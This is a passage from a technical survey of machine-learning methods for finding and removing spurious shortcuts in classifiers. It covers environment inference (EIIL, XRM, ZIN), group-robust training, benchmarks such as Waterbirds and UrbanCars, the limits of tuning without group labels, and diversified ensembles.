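Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ is a number that multiplies the model's outputs. Training holds $w$ at 1 and checks whether a slightly larger or smaller value would lower the loss in each environment. If it would, the model is underconfident or overconfident there. A background rule can have the right confidence for either photographer, but not for both.

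IRM needs the data to be divided into groups across which the shortcut's link to the label varies. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, it doesn't need anyone to label the shortcut, and the shortcut doesn't have to be the easier feature to learn.

### Finding the worst possible split

EIIL finds such a division by using the IRM penalty in reverse.

1. Take a reference model $\tilde{\Phi}$, usually from standard training, and freeze it.
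2. Give each training image $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the penalty as large as possible:
$$\max_{q}\; \Big\| \nabla_{w} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde{\Phi}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|_{w=1}$$
3. Freeze the split and train a new model from scratch, with IRM or Group DRO.

A simplified Waterbirds shows what the second step does. Suppose the two classes are equally common, the background is right for 95% of the images, and the reference model gives 95% probability to whichever class the background suggests. With the usual logistic loss, each image with a matching background contributes −0.147 to the derivative with respect to $w$, and each exception contributes +2.80. Over the whole dataset these cancel:

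$$0.95 \times (-0.147) + 0.05 \times 2.80 \approx 0$$

A random split leaves the cancellation intact in both halves. The penalty is largest when one environment contains all the exceptions and the other contains the rest of the images. Creager and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance separates the examples where the shortcut is right from those where it is wrong.

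On Waterbirds, Group DRO with the inferred environments reached 78.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 60.3% for standard training and 84.6% for Group DRO with true group labels. A coloured-digit dataset comes with two environments, in which colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time. IRM scored 65.5% with these environments and 68.4% with the ones EIIL inferred, while standard training scored 13.8%. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the ceiling is 75%. The supplied environments differ only modestly in how well colour predicts the label, whereas EIIL can search for the split that makes this difference largest.

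EIIL's weak point is its reference model. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels to below 10%, the digit's shape became a better predictor than its colour, so the reference model learned the shape and EIIL failed. EIIL therefore partly relies on the shortcut being learned first, an assumption IRM doesn't make. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better with a partly trained reference model, which JTT also uses. On CivilComments, with a faster version of the search, the inferred environments were the examples the reference model classified correctly and those it misclassified. The misclassified examples are the same error set that JTT uses, but EIIL passes them to a different training method.

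### Cross-Risk Minimisation

It is hard to stop training a first model at the right moment because it soon memorises the exceptions. Cross-Risk Minimisation (XRM), the method in *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by judging each image with a network that has not trained on it.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and start two networks, A and B. A trains on one half and B on the other, with a loss that gives the classes equal weight.
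2. At every step, each network also classifies the half it doesn't train on. If its answer differs from an image's current label, XRM may replace that label with the answer. The probability of this is
$$\Big(p - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\, \frac{K}{K-1}$$
where $p$ is the network's confidence in its answer and $K$ is the number of classes.
3. Repeat the process with different training settings, and keep the pair of networks for which the most labels differ from the originals at the end.
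4. Put an image in environment 1 if A or B, or both, get its original label wrong, and in environment 0 if both get it right. Combine this with the class to form groups.
5. Train a new model on the original labels with Group DRO or another group-based method.

One of the 56 waterbirds on land might fall in A's half. At the start, B's confidence is near 50%, no better than guessing, so the chance of a flip is close to zero. After some training, B has learned that forests usually mean landbirds, and it predicts "landbird" with 90% confidence. With two classes, the probability of a flip is $(0.9 - 0.5) \times 2 = 0.8$, so the label will probably change to "landbird", and A will then train on the image with that label.

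The flip makes this image one more example of the background rule, when A might otherwise have memorised the bird as an exception. A then follows the rule more closely when it classifies B's half, which flips more labels there, and the process repeats. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". By the end, both networks should classify the bird as a landbird. Its original label is "waterbird", so XRM puts it in the group of waterbirds in environment 1, and Group DRO trains on it as a waterbird. A typical waterbird on water keeps its label throughout and ends up in environment 0.

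Two ordinary networks trained without flips would classify many exceptions correctly and so leave them in the wrong environment. Developers can also count flips to choose the training settings without group labels. On Waterbirds, the count closely tracked the final model's worst-group accuracy. That accuracy reached 88.1% with XRM's groups and 86.5% with human-labelled groups.

The same procedure can point to shortcuts that nobody has annotated. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, XRM put planes against blue skies and deer on green landscapes in one environment, and less typical images in the other, environment 1. This suggests that background colour was a shortcut for both classes. But environment 1, like JTT's error set, can also include mislabelled images.

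### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Zhu and colleagues divide the images in a similar way, into those a biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, but they change both the classifier and the trainer. They keep CLIP frozen and train only small linear classifiers on its image representations. The "project" step is the removal of class-name directions mentioned earlier. If the rows of $Z$ are the text representations of the class names, it multiplies each image representation by

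$$\Pi = I - Z^{\top}(ZZ^{\top})^{-1}Z$$

A classifier trained on what is left makes its mistakes, and each combination of a class with "right" or "wrong" becomes a group.

The "probe" step trains a second linear classifier on the full representations to predict the group. During training, it adds $\tau \ln \beta_g$ to each group's score, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is usually close to 1. If the inferred groups were exact and $\tau$ were 1, this would lower the score by about 4.5 for waterbirds on land (1.2% of the data) but only 0.3 for landbirds on land (73%). The classifier therefore has to learn higher scores for the rare group to fit it. The adjustment isn't applied when the model is used, so the rare group is no longer at a disadvantage. The "aggregate" step then sums the weights of the groups in each class to produce an ordinary bird classifier.

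The table shows worst-group accuracy with a CLIP ResNet-50. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Without the handicap | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Without the projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
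| True groups instead of inferred ones | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Using the projection to improve group inference added 21 points on CelebA. It added less than three on Waterbirds, where most of the gain came from the trainer. The full method came within three points of the results with true groups on all three datasets, but it lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 93.5% to 88.3%.

### When there is more than one shortcut

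EIIL, XRM and Project-Probe-Aggregate all divide the data in two. This suits Waterbirds, which has one planted shortcut. Suppose a dataset has two shortcuts, a background and an object beside the bird, and each independently matches the label 95% of the time. If the first model follows the background, the split puts examples where the background matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. The object still matches the label 95% of the time in both. The invariance condition therefore treats the object as a stable feature the model should use, so training for invariance does not discourage the model from using it.

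Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, tested several methods on digits with two background colours. In training, the left colour was the usual one for the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. Their own method, DebiAN, tries to deal with several shortcuts by searching for them throughout training. It alternates between two networks. The *discoverer* assigns the images of each class to two groups so as to maximise the difference in the classifier's average confidence in the correct answer. Its loss is

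$$-\ln \big|\bar{P}_{+} - \bar{P}_{-}\big|$$

where $\bar{P}_{+}$ and $\bar{P}_{-}$ are those averages, with a further penalty for putting nearly every image in one group. The *classifier* then trains with extra weight on the group where it does worse. Once it stops relying on one colour, the discoverer can in principle find the other.

| Colours that are usual for the digit | Standard training | Learning from Failure | EIIL | DebiAN |
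|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Left only | 97.1% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Right only | 27.5% | 98.6% | 70.8% | 76.5% |
| Neither | 5.2% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.0% |

Learning from Failure's biased network found only the left-colour shortcut, and its main network learned to rely on the right colour instead. DebiAN did best when neither colour helped, but its 16.0% accuracy is not much better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

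### The UrbanCars experiments

Li, Evtimov and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022). In their dataset, UrbanCars, a model has to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car appears on an urban or country background, next to an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other, so both mismatch in only 0.25%. *ExMap* gives the total as 8,000 images, so both mismatch in about 20.

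The table shows accuracy on images mixed in the same proportions as the training data, then the change in percentage points when the background, the object or both don't match the car. "One pass" and "two passes" refer to how long the first model trained.

| Method | Usual mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
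| Group DRO, both shortcuts labelled | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Learning from Failure | 97.2% | −11.6 | −18.4 | −63.2 |
| Just Train Twice, one pass | 95.9% | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, two passes | 94.6% | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, one pass | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
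| EIIL, two passes | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| DebiAN | 98.0% | −14.9 | −10.5 | −69.0 |

EIIL with a reference model trained for one pass nearly removed the background problem but more than doubled the object problem. With a second pass, the pattern reversed. Li and colleagues traced this to the order in which a network learns the two shortcuts. After one pass, the reference model's answers agreed with the background on 82.6% of validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two, both figures were between 71% and 72%. The model's mistakes therefore reveal different shortcuts depending on when training stops, and no single stopping point reveals both well. DebiAN, which doesn't depend on a stopping point, performed almost the same as standard training.

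The same thing happened with shortcuts nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Li and colleagues applied Learning from Failure, JTT, EIIL and DebiAN to ImageNet, and each method made the model more sensitive to at least one of watermark, texture and background.

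### Why fixing one shortcut can expose another

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a simple mathematical account of these results. In one version, a feature that is right with probability $\rho$ has strength $\ln \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The model adds the strengths of the features that point to the correct class, subtracts the strengths of those that point to the wrong one, and answers correctly if the total is positive.

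Suppose the car's shape points to the correct class 90% of the time, and the background and object each do so 95% of the time. Their strengths are then 2.20, 2.94 and 2.94. The table covers images in which the shape points to the correct class.

| What the model can use | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, background and object | 2.20 | 2.20 | −3.69 |
| Shape and background | −0.75 | 5.14 | −0.75 |
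| Shape only | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Removing the object makes the model fail when only the background is wrong, because a helpful object had been cancelling out the misleading background. The background's strength stays at 2.94 throughout. A wider gap on UrbanCars therefore doesn't prove that the network relies more on the second shortcut than it did before.

Alavi also proves that in this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even though individual groups can get worse. UrbanCars fits this pattern, since every method in the table did at least slightly better than standard training when both shortcuts were misleading. A test on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, fits it too. Randomising the background in training raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but on images where only the watermark was misleading, accuracy fell from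 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

The losses can be much larger when many shortcuts remain. In another experiment, Alavi gave a network eight shortcuts and removed four. On images where only some of the remaining four were misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. A developer who finds and fixes half the shortcuts can make a model much less accurate in situations nobody has thought to test.

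### Results on UrbanCars since 2022

The most successful methods on UrbanCars mostly start with both shortcuts known. Li and colleagues trained separate final layers on images with altered backgrounds and images with altered objects, then combined the layers' outputs according to which change each test image seemed to contain. Accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both shortcuts were misleading. *GRIT* (2025) uses pairs of images that differ in a single shortcut. With 256 pairs, worst-group accuracy was 56.7% when only the background differed, 43.8% when only the object differed, and 71.9% when the set mixed both kinds of pair.

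Alavi compared newer methods on the same dataset. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 20.0%, JTT 71.2% and Group DRO 80.5%. His own method, which edits suspected shortcuts out of the training images, reached 94.1% when it could choose from a library that already contained the right edits. With automatically generated edits, it reached 72.0%.

ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method, reached 88.5% in the same comparison, using class labels on the validation data but no group labels. This result is well above Group DRO's and suggests that a method can sometimes handle two shortcuts without being told about either. But on both versions of Spawrious, another image benchmark with misleading backgrounds, ShortcutProbe did no better than standard training.

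## What error-based and group-inference methods still need to be told

Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and EIIL all train without group labels, but each has settings to choose, such as how long to train the first model. Researchers usually choose them by comparing worst-group accuracy on a *validation set*, which is labelled examples kept apart from the training data. Calculating that accuracy requires group labels on the validation examples, so a method described as using "no group labels" usually avoids them only in the training data. Nobody can write the validation labels without knowing the shortcut.

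To test how much this matters, Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once for average accuracy on the validation set and once for worst-group accuracy. The table shows the resulting worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
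| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned on the average, all three do worse than standard training tuned with group labels, which gets 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. A model that uses only the background already scores about 95% on images like those in the Waterbirds training set, so a setting that weakens the shortcut can easily look like a mistake. Liu and colleagues found that tuning on the average typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, whereas these methods need shorter training or a stronger penalty.

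Most published comparisons also depend on group labels. Creager and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to tune every method they tested on CivilComments, including EIIL. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used group labels to choose the final version of every method, including those designed to work without them.

When group labels are missing, a common fallback is worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary class labels. The benchmark study *Change is Hard* (2023) and *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) both use it. On Waterbirds, it can expose a model that calls every bird a landbird, but not one that classifies by background, because the background matches the class in 95.0% of each class's training images. When Pezeshki and colleagues gave Group DRO class labels instead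 of group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 67.3% on Waterbirds and 68.4% on CelebA, compared with 86.5% and 88.3% with human group labels.

### How many labelled examples are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned Just Train Twice on smaller and smaller parts of the validation set, again using group labels.

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
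| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The caption says the drop with a twentieth of the validation set occurs on CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, and a twentieth of the CelebA set is 993. A twentieth of the Waterbirds set is only about 60 images, and only a handful show waterbirds on land, so a single prediction can noticeably change the measured accuracy for that group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the same difficulty. On one version of CelebA, the setting with the best validation score did not work best on test data, so the researchers ended up with a worse model.

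Labelling a hundred images takes very little effort, but knowing what to label is harder. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method must already be aware of the shortcut and define the groups accordingly.

Someone who has such a labelled set can also use it more directly. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a small set with group labels is enough to retrain the last layer of an ordinary network, with excellent results. Deep feature reweighting, one such method, freezes the rest of the network and retrains the last layer on a validation set with equal numbers of examples from each group. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists the method's worst-group accuracy as 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, well above Just Train Twice on both. So there is little reason to use Just Train Twice when group labels exist, and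 it performs badly without them.

Jo and colleagues chose settings for their optimal-transport method without group labels, but they used a validation set that had been balanced in advance. They gave the method the whole Waterbirds validation set with class labels only, and chose its settings by mean validation accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% when they used group labels. Within each class of the validation set, half the birds are on the "wrong" background, so a model that uses only the background gets about 50%, and mean accuracy is enough to reveal the shortcut. (Liu and colleagues' average probably didn't reveal it because they weighted the groups by their share of the training data.) Jo and colleagues say that their result depends on validation data that resemble the test data. A developer who doesn't know about the background would normally set aside some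 of the training data instead, where only 5% of images show a bird on the "wrong" background.

### Choosing settings without any group labels

Pezeshki and colleagues designed XRM to do without group labels on the validation data too. They use the flip count to choose the networks' settings, and they infer groups for the validation images and tune Group DRO on those. The table gives worst-group accuracy for methods that use no group labels in training or validation. For comparison, it includes Group DRO with human group labels in both.

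| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 66.4% | 54.3% | 67.9% | 67.2% | 63.9% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 57.3% | 42.2% | 56.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% | 58.9% |
| BAM | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| XRM with Group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% | 80.4% |
| Group DRO (human labels) | 86.5% | 88.3% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 80.5% |

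Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice do worse on average than standard training in this comparison, while XRM nearly matches Group DRO with human labels. BAM is almost level with XRM in Pezeshki and colleagues' table and beats it on two of the four datasets, although they call Just Train Twice the second-best method without group information. They took the figures for Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice and BAM from earlier papers, so the conditions were not identical. The 71.2% for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds is almost nine points above what Liu and colleagues measured when they tuned for average accuracy.

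On coloured digits, Group DRO reached 69.7% with XRM's groups and 10.1% with the groups supplied with the data. This is probably because, in this kind of dataset, colour predicts the label better than shape does in both supplied environments, so minimising the loss in the worse environment still favours colour. XRM instead separates the images where colour predicts the label correctly from those where it doesn't.

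Garg and colleagues also choose settings without group labels, using a network shaped like a tree. They train an ordinary classifier for one to three passes over the data, then split each class into an "easy" branch for the images it got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. Training continues with a separate output for each branch. A new image goes to the branch with the highest score, which gives it a class and marks it as easy or hard. To compare settings, they group the validation images by predicted branch and use the lowest accuracy in any group, which they call pseudo worst-group accuracy. The method reached a true worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA.

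Over the course of training, the rank correlation between the pseudo figure and the true one (1 means both put everything in the same order) was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits and 0.71 on skin lesions. It was only 0.43 on a handwritten-digit task in which the digit 8 is rare. Standard training already had 93.9% worst-group accuracy on that task, so the first classifier got many of the 8s right and its mistakes were a poor guide to the rare group.

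Garg and colleagues put the underlying assumption into a formula. Let $\rho$ be the share of training images on which the shortcut is right, and $\varepsilon$ the probability that the first model's answer departs from the shortcut, taken to be the same for every image. The share of exceptions among the first model's mistakes is then

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

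With $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, exceptions make up 72% of the mistakes. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the figure is 17%, and at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it is 5%, the same as in the training data, so the mistakes give no information about the shortcut. (In the Just Train Twice error set on Waterbirds, about 46% of the images were exceptions.)

Flip counts and pseudo worst-group accuracy depend on the same assumption as the methods they are used to tune. A high flip count shows that XRM's networks have learned some easy pattern in place of the original labels, but not whether the designers wanted the model to use that pattern.

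### Opposite processes that produce the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no selection rule can remove this dependence for a method that sees only inputs and labels. Their example uses images with two features, each with two possible values. In the coloured-digit version, the features are the digit's shape and colour. The images come from two environments of equal size, and nobody has recorded which environment each image came from.

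In the first process, shape is the intended feature:

1. Choose the shape by tossing a fair coin.
2. Set the label to match the shape with probability 0.75.
3. Set the colour to match the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, which is 0.85 overall.

In the second process, colour is the intended feature:

1. Choose the colour by tossing a fair coin.
2. Set the label to match the colour with probability 0.85.
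3. Set the shape to match the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, which is 0.75 overall.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result for both.

| Features that match the label | Shape intended | Colour intended | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
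| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

In both processes, each row divides equally between the two labels, so the joint distribution of shape, colour and label is the same. More data can't help, because even infinite datasets from the two processes would look the same. A method that learns to use shape is right in the first case and wrong in the second, and the reverse is true for a method that learns to use colour.

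The processes are easy to tell apart if the environments are known. In the first process, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour's match rate rises from 80% in one to 90% in the other. In the second process, colour stays at 85% and shape falls from 80% to 70%. Mixing the environments leaves only the averages, which are 75% for shape and 85% for colour for both processes.

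Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that this holds beyond the example. Whenever data from several environments are mixed, some other process would have produced the same distribution with at least one of the original shortcuts as an intended feature. A method that isn't told which environment each example came from can therefore succeed only by assuming something about what shortcuts are like. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that this applies to XRM too.

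### Coloured digits with the roles reversed

The standard coloured-digit dataset follows the first process. Lin and colleagues built a second dataset that follows the other process, with the roles of shape and colour reversed, and tested existing methods on both. The table gives accuracy on the test images, where the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environments known? | Shape intended | Colour intended |
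|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL does the same thing on both datasets, though it scores well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model follows shape in a proportion $s$ of the images where shape and colour point to different labels, and gives the shared label when they agree. Its test accuracy should then be $0.10 + 0.65s$ when shape is intended and $0.85 - 0.75s$ when colour is. EIIL's two scores give values for $s$ of 88% and 90%. For standard training, both values are about 7%, and for Learning from Failure they are 17% and 14%. Only IRM, which is given the environments, changes its behaviour between the datasets, with $s$ falling from 87% when shape is intended to almost zero when colour is.

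Pezeshki and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on XRM, varying both which feature was intended and which one matched the label more often in training. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that uses only the intended feature.

| Intended feature | Shape matches label in training | Colour matches label in training | Standard training | XRM | Intended feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
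| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | 85% | 75% | 75% | 40% | 75% |

Colour is the simpler feature for a network to learn. Standard training does better than XRM whenever the intended feature is colour, and worse whenever it is shape. The sizes of the gaps are less reliable than their direction. The first two rows have indistinguishable training data once the environments are mixed, so the same procedure should produce nearly the same model for both. Yet a standard model that scores 85% in the second row must follow colour almost every time colour and shape conflict, and would score about 10% in the first row, not the 37% reported. Something other than the mixed data, perhaps the choice of settings, must have differed between the runs.

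Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure, EIIL and XRM all assume that the shortcut is the feature a network learns first. This is reasonable for backgrounds and watermarks. It would be wrong for a network that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because colour is easy to learn and is also what the designers want the network to use. These methods would train that network to ignore colour, its best evidence of ripeness.

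EIIL's effect also depends on how well the shortcut predicts the label compared with the intended feature. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, the shortcut predicted the label correctly 99.9% of the time in the first half of the data and 70% in the second, or about 85% overall. When the intended feature was correct 80% of the time, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from 25.8% to 49.2%. When the intended feature was correct 90% of the time, EIIL lowered that accuracy from 57.3% to 16.8%. Lin and colleagues suggest that EIIL's first model may have learned both features instead of only the shortcut.

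### Splitting the data by time or place

Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, uses extra information that often comes free with the data, such as when or where somebody took a photograph. This *auxiliary variable*, $Z$, doesn't have to identify the shortcut or the environments. ZIN learns a function $\rho$ that uses $Z$ to divide the examples among $K$ environments, while a model learns features $\Phi$ and a shared classifier $\omega$:

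$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the average loss over all the data, and $R_k$ is the part of it that comes from environment $k$. The difference in brackets is the improvement from replacing the shared classifier with one trained for that environment. If the model's features predict the label in the same way in every environment, separate classifiers bring no improvement. ZIN divides the data into environments to make the improvement as large as possible, and trains the model's features to keep it small.

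EIIL also looks for the worst division, but it can assign each example individually. With the coloured digits, such a search could put every image whose shape matches its label in one environment and all the others in a second. Shape would then predict the label perfectly in the first environment and always fail in the second, so the intended feature would look unstable. A division by date can't do this unless the date is related to whether shape and label match.

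The auxiliary variable has to meet two conditions. $H(Y \mid X)$ denotes the uncertainty that remains about the label $Y$ when $X$ is known.

1. Once the intended features $X_v$ are known, no division by $Z$ gives any further information about the label: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
2. For each shortcut $X_s$, some division by $Z$ changes how well the shortcut predicts the label: $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C$ for some $\rho$ and some $C > 0$.

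Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds exactly the intended features if both conditions are met, provided that the model's task is to choose among separate features and a few technical assumptions hold. ZIN discards an intended feature if the first condition fails and keeps a shortcut if the second fails. The first condition rules out any variable that directly causes the label or results from it, since such a variable would help predict the label even when the intended features are known.

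In the simulation where EIIL fell to 16.8%, ZIN used the time of each example and reached 85.4%, almost the same as IRM with the true environments (85.5%). Lin and colleagues also tried it on real data:

- **House prices.** The models trained on houses built up to 1950 and predicted the prices of newer ones. With the year of construction as $Z$, the mean squared error was 0.334, compared with 0.476 for standard training and 0.963 for EIIL.
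- **Land cover.** The models learned to recognise types of land from satellite data outside Africa, and the test was on Africa. Standard training scored 58.3%, EIIL 64.8%, and ZIN 66.1% with location as $Z$ but only 62.5% with climate. Climate helps determine what grows on a piece of land, so it breaks the first condition.
- **Smiling faces.** Here the task was to recognise smiles in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut. Worst-case accuracy was 47.6% for standard training. ZIN scored 47.6% with one other facial attribute as $Z$, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, scored 75.0%.

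One of the seven attributes in the last test was high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheeks, so this attribute may partly be an effect of the label and violate the first condition. In the same test, one attribute alone brought no improvement, so a developer can't count on a single convenient variable.

Nobody can directly check the second condition for an unknown shortcut. Experience with text suggests that natural divisions of the data often fail it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* reports that invariant training helped little when earlier researchers used the genres in MultiNLI as environments, but did better when they built the environments around a known bias.

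The same paper shows how well invariant training can work under good conditions. The researchers planted shortcuts in three text datasets in three different ways, varied the shortcuts' strength between two training environments, and reversed them in the test data. IRM beat standard training on the reversed data in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training set. In another test, on short biographies, people's gender matched the one typical of their profession 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. IRM raised accuracy on reversed data from 43.4% to 78.8%, but the researchers needed gender labels to build the environments.

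How different the environments are can matter more than how many there are. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed this in a simplified linear model with known environments. They use $\gamma$ for the largest difference between environments in the average value of a shortcut feature, given the intended features. When the label itself drives the shortcut, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

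$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each, but doubling the difference between them cuts it to a quarter. Two hospitals that use chest drains very differently could therefore be more useful than a dozen with the same habits. This formula also requires the environments to vary every shortcut, because a large change in one can leave another undetected.

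Even with suitable environments, the problem may be impractical to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct artificial datasets in which an exhaustive search would find the intended feature from a reasonable number of examples, but would take exponential time. They show that any fast algorithm for these datasets would also solve another problem that they assume to be hard. This is a worst-case result that depends on that assumption, so it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for ordinary image datasets. A more basic limit is that $\gamma$ is zero if the shortcut behaves the same way in every environment, and then even unlimited data may not reveal the intended feature. The extreme case is a shortcut that always matches the label in every environment.

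## Training an ensemble to disagree

Suppose every cow in a set of training photographs is on grass and every camel is on sand. "Classify by animal" and "classify by background" then give the same answer on every image, so reweighting or regrouping the images cannot favour the animal. But a developer may have unlabelled photographs from the place where the model will be used, and a few may show a camel on grass or a cow on sand. These images are useful even without labels, because the two rules classify them differently.

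Lee and colleagues, who use this example, train a network on both collections so that it learns both rules, then use a few labels from a person to choose between the rules. The labelled training examples are the *source data* and the unlabelled ones are the *target data*. Using extra information to pick the intended rule is called *disambiguation*.

### Why an ordinary ensemble repeats the shortcut

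The simplest way to try to get several rules is to train several networks from different random starting points, but the networks can all end up relying on the same feature. Shah and colleagues tried this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using artificial data with one simple but noisy feature and several more complicated ones. Every network relied on the simple feature, so they all misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all had 75% test accuracy.

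An ensemble did help when all the features were equally simple, because different networks then settled on different features. But networks don't always diverge like this. In a test with three input features, Lee and colleagues found that each independently trained network used a roughly equal mixture of all three.

### DivDis and independent answers

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head has to classify the source data correctly. On the target data, a penalty pushes each pair of heads towards statistical independence, which means that one head's answers give no information about the other's. The penalty is the *mutual information* between the two heads' answers:

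$$I(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\, \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\, p_2(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target images on which head 1 outputs $a$ and head 2 outputs $b$, $p_1(a)$ is the share on which head 1 outputs $a$, and $p_2(b)$ is the share on which head 2 outputs $b$. The table gives the penalty when the target images contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand.

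| What the two heads use | Same answer | Different answers | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, background | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Background, background reversed | 0% | 100% | 0.69 |
| Background, animal | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The middle row shows why Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information instead of simply rewarding disagreement. A head that gives the opposite of the other head's answer on every target image still relies on the background, and the penalty is as large for this head as for a perfect copy.

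The full objective is

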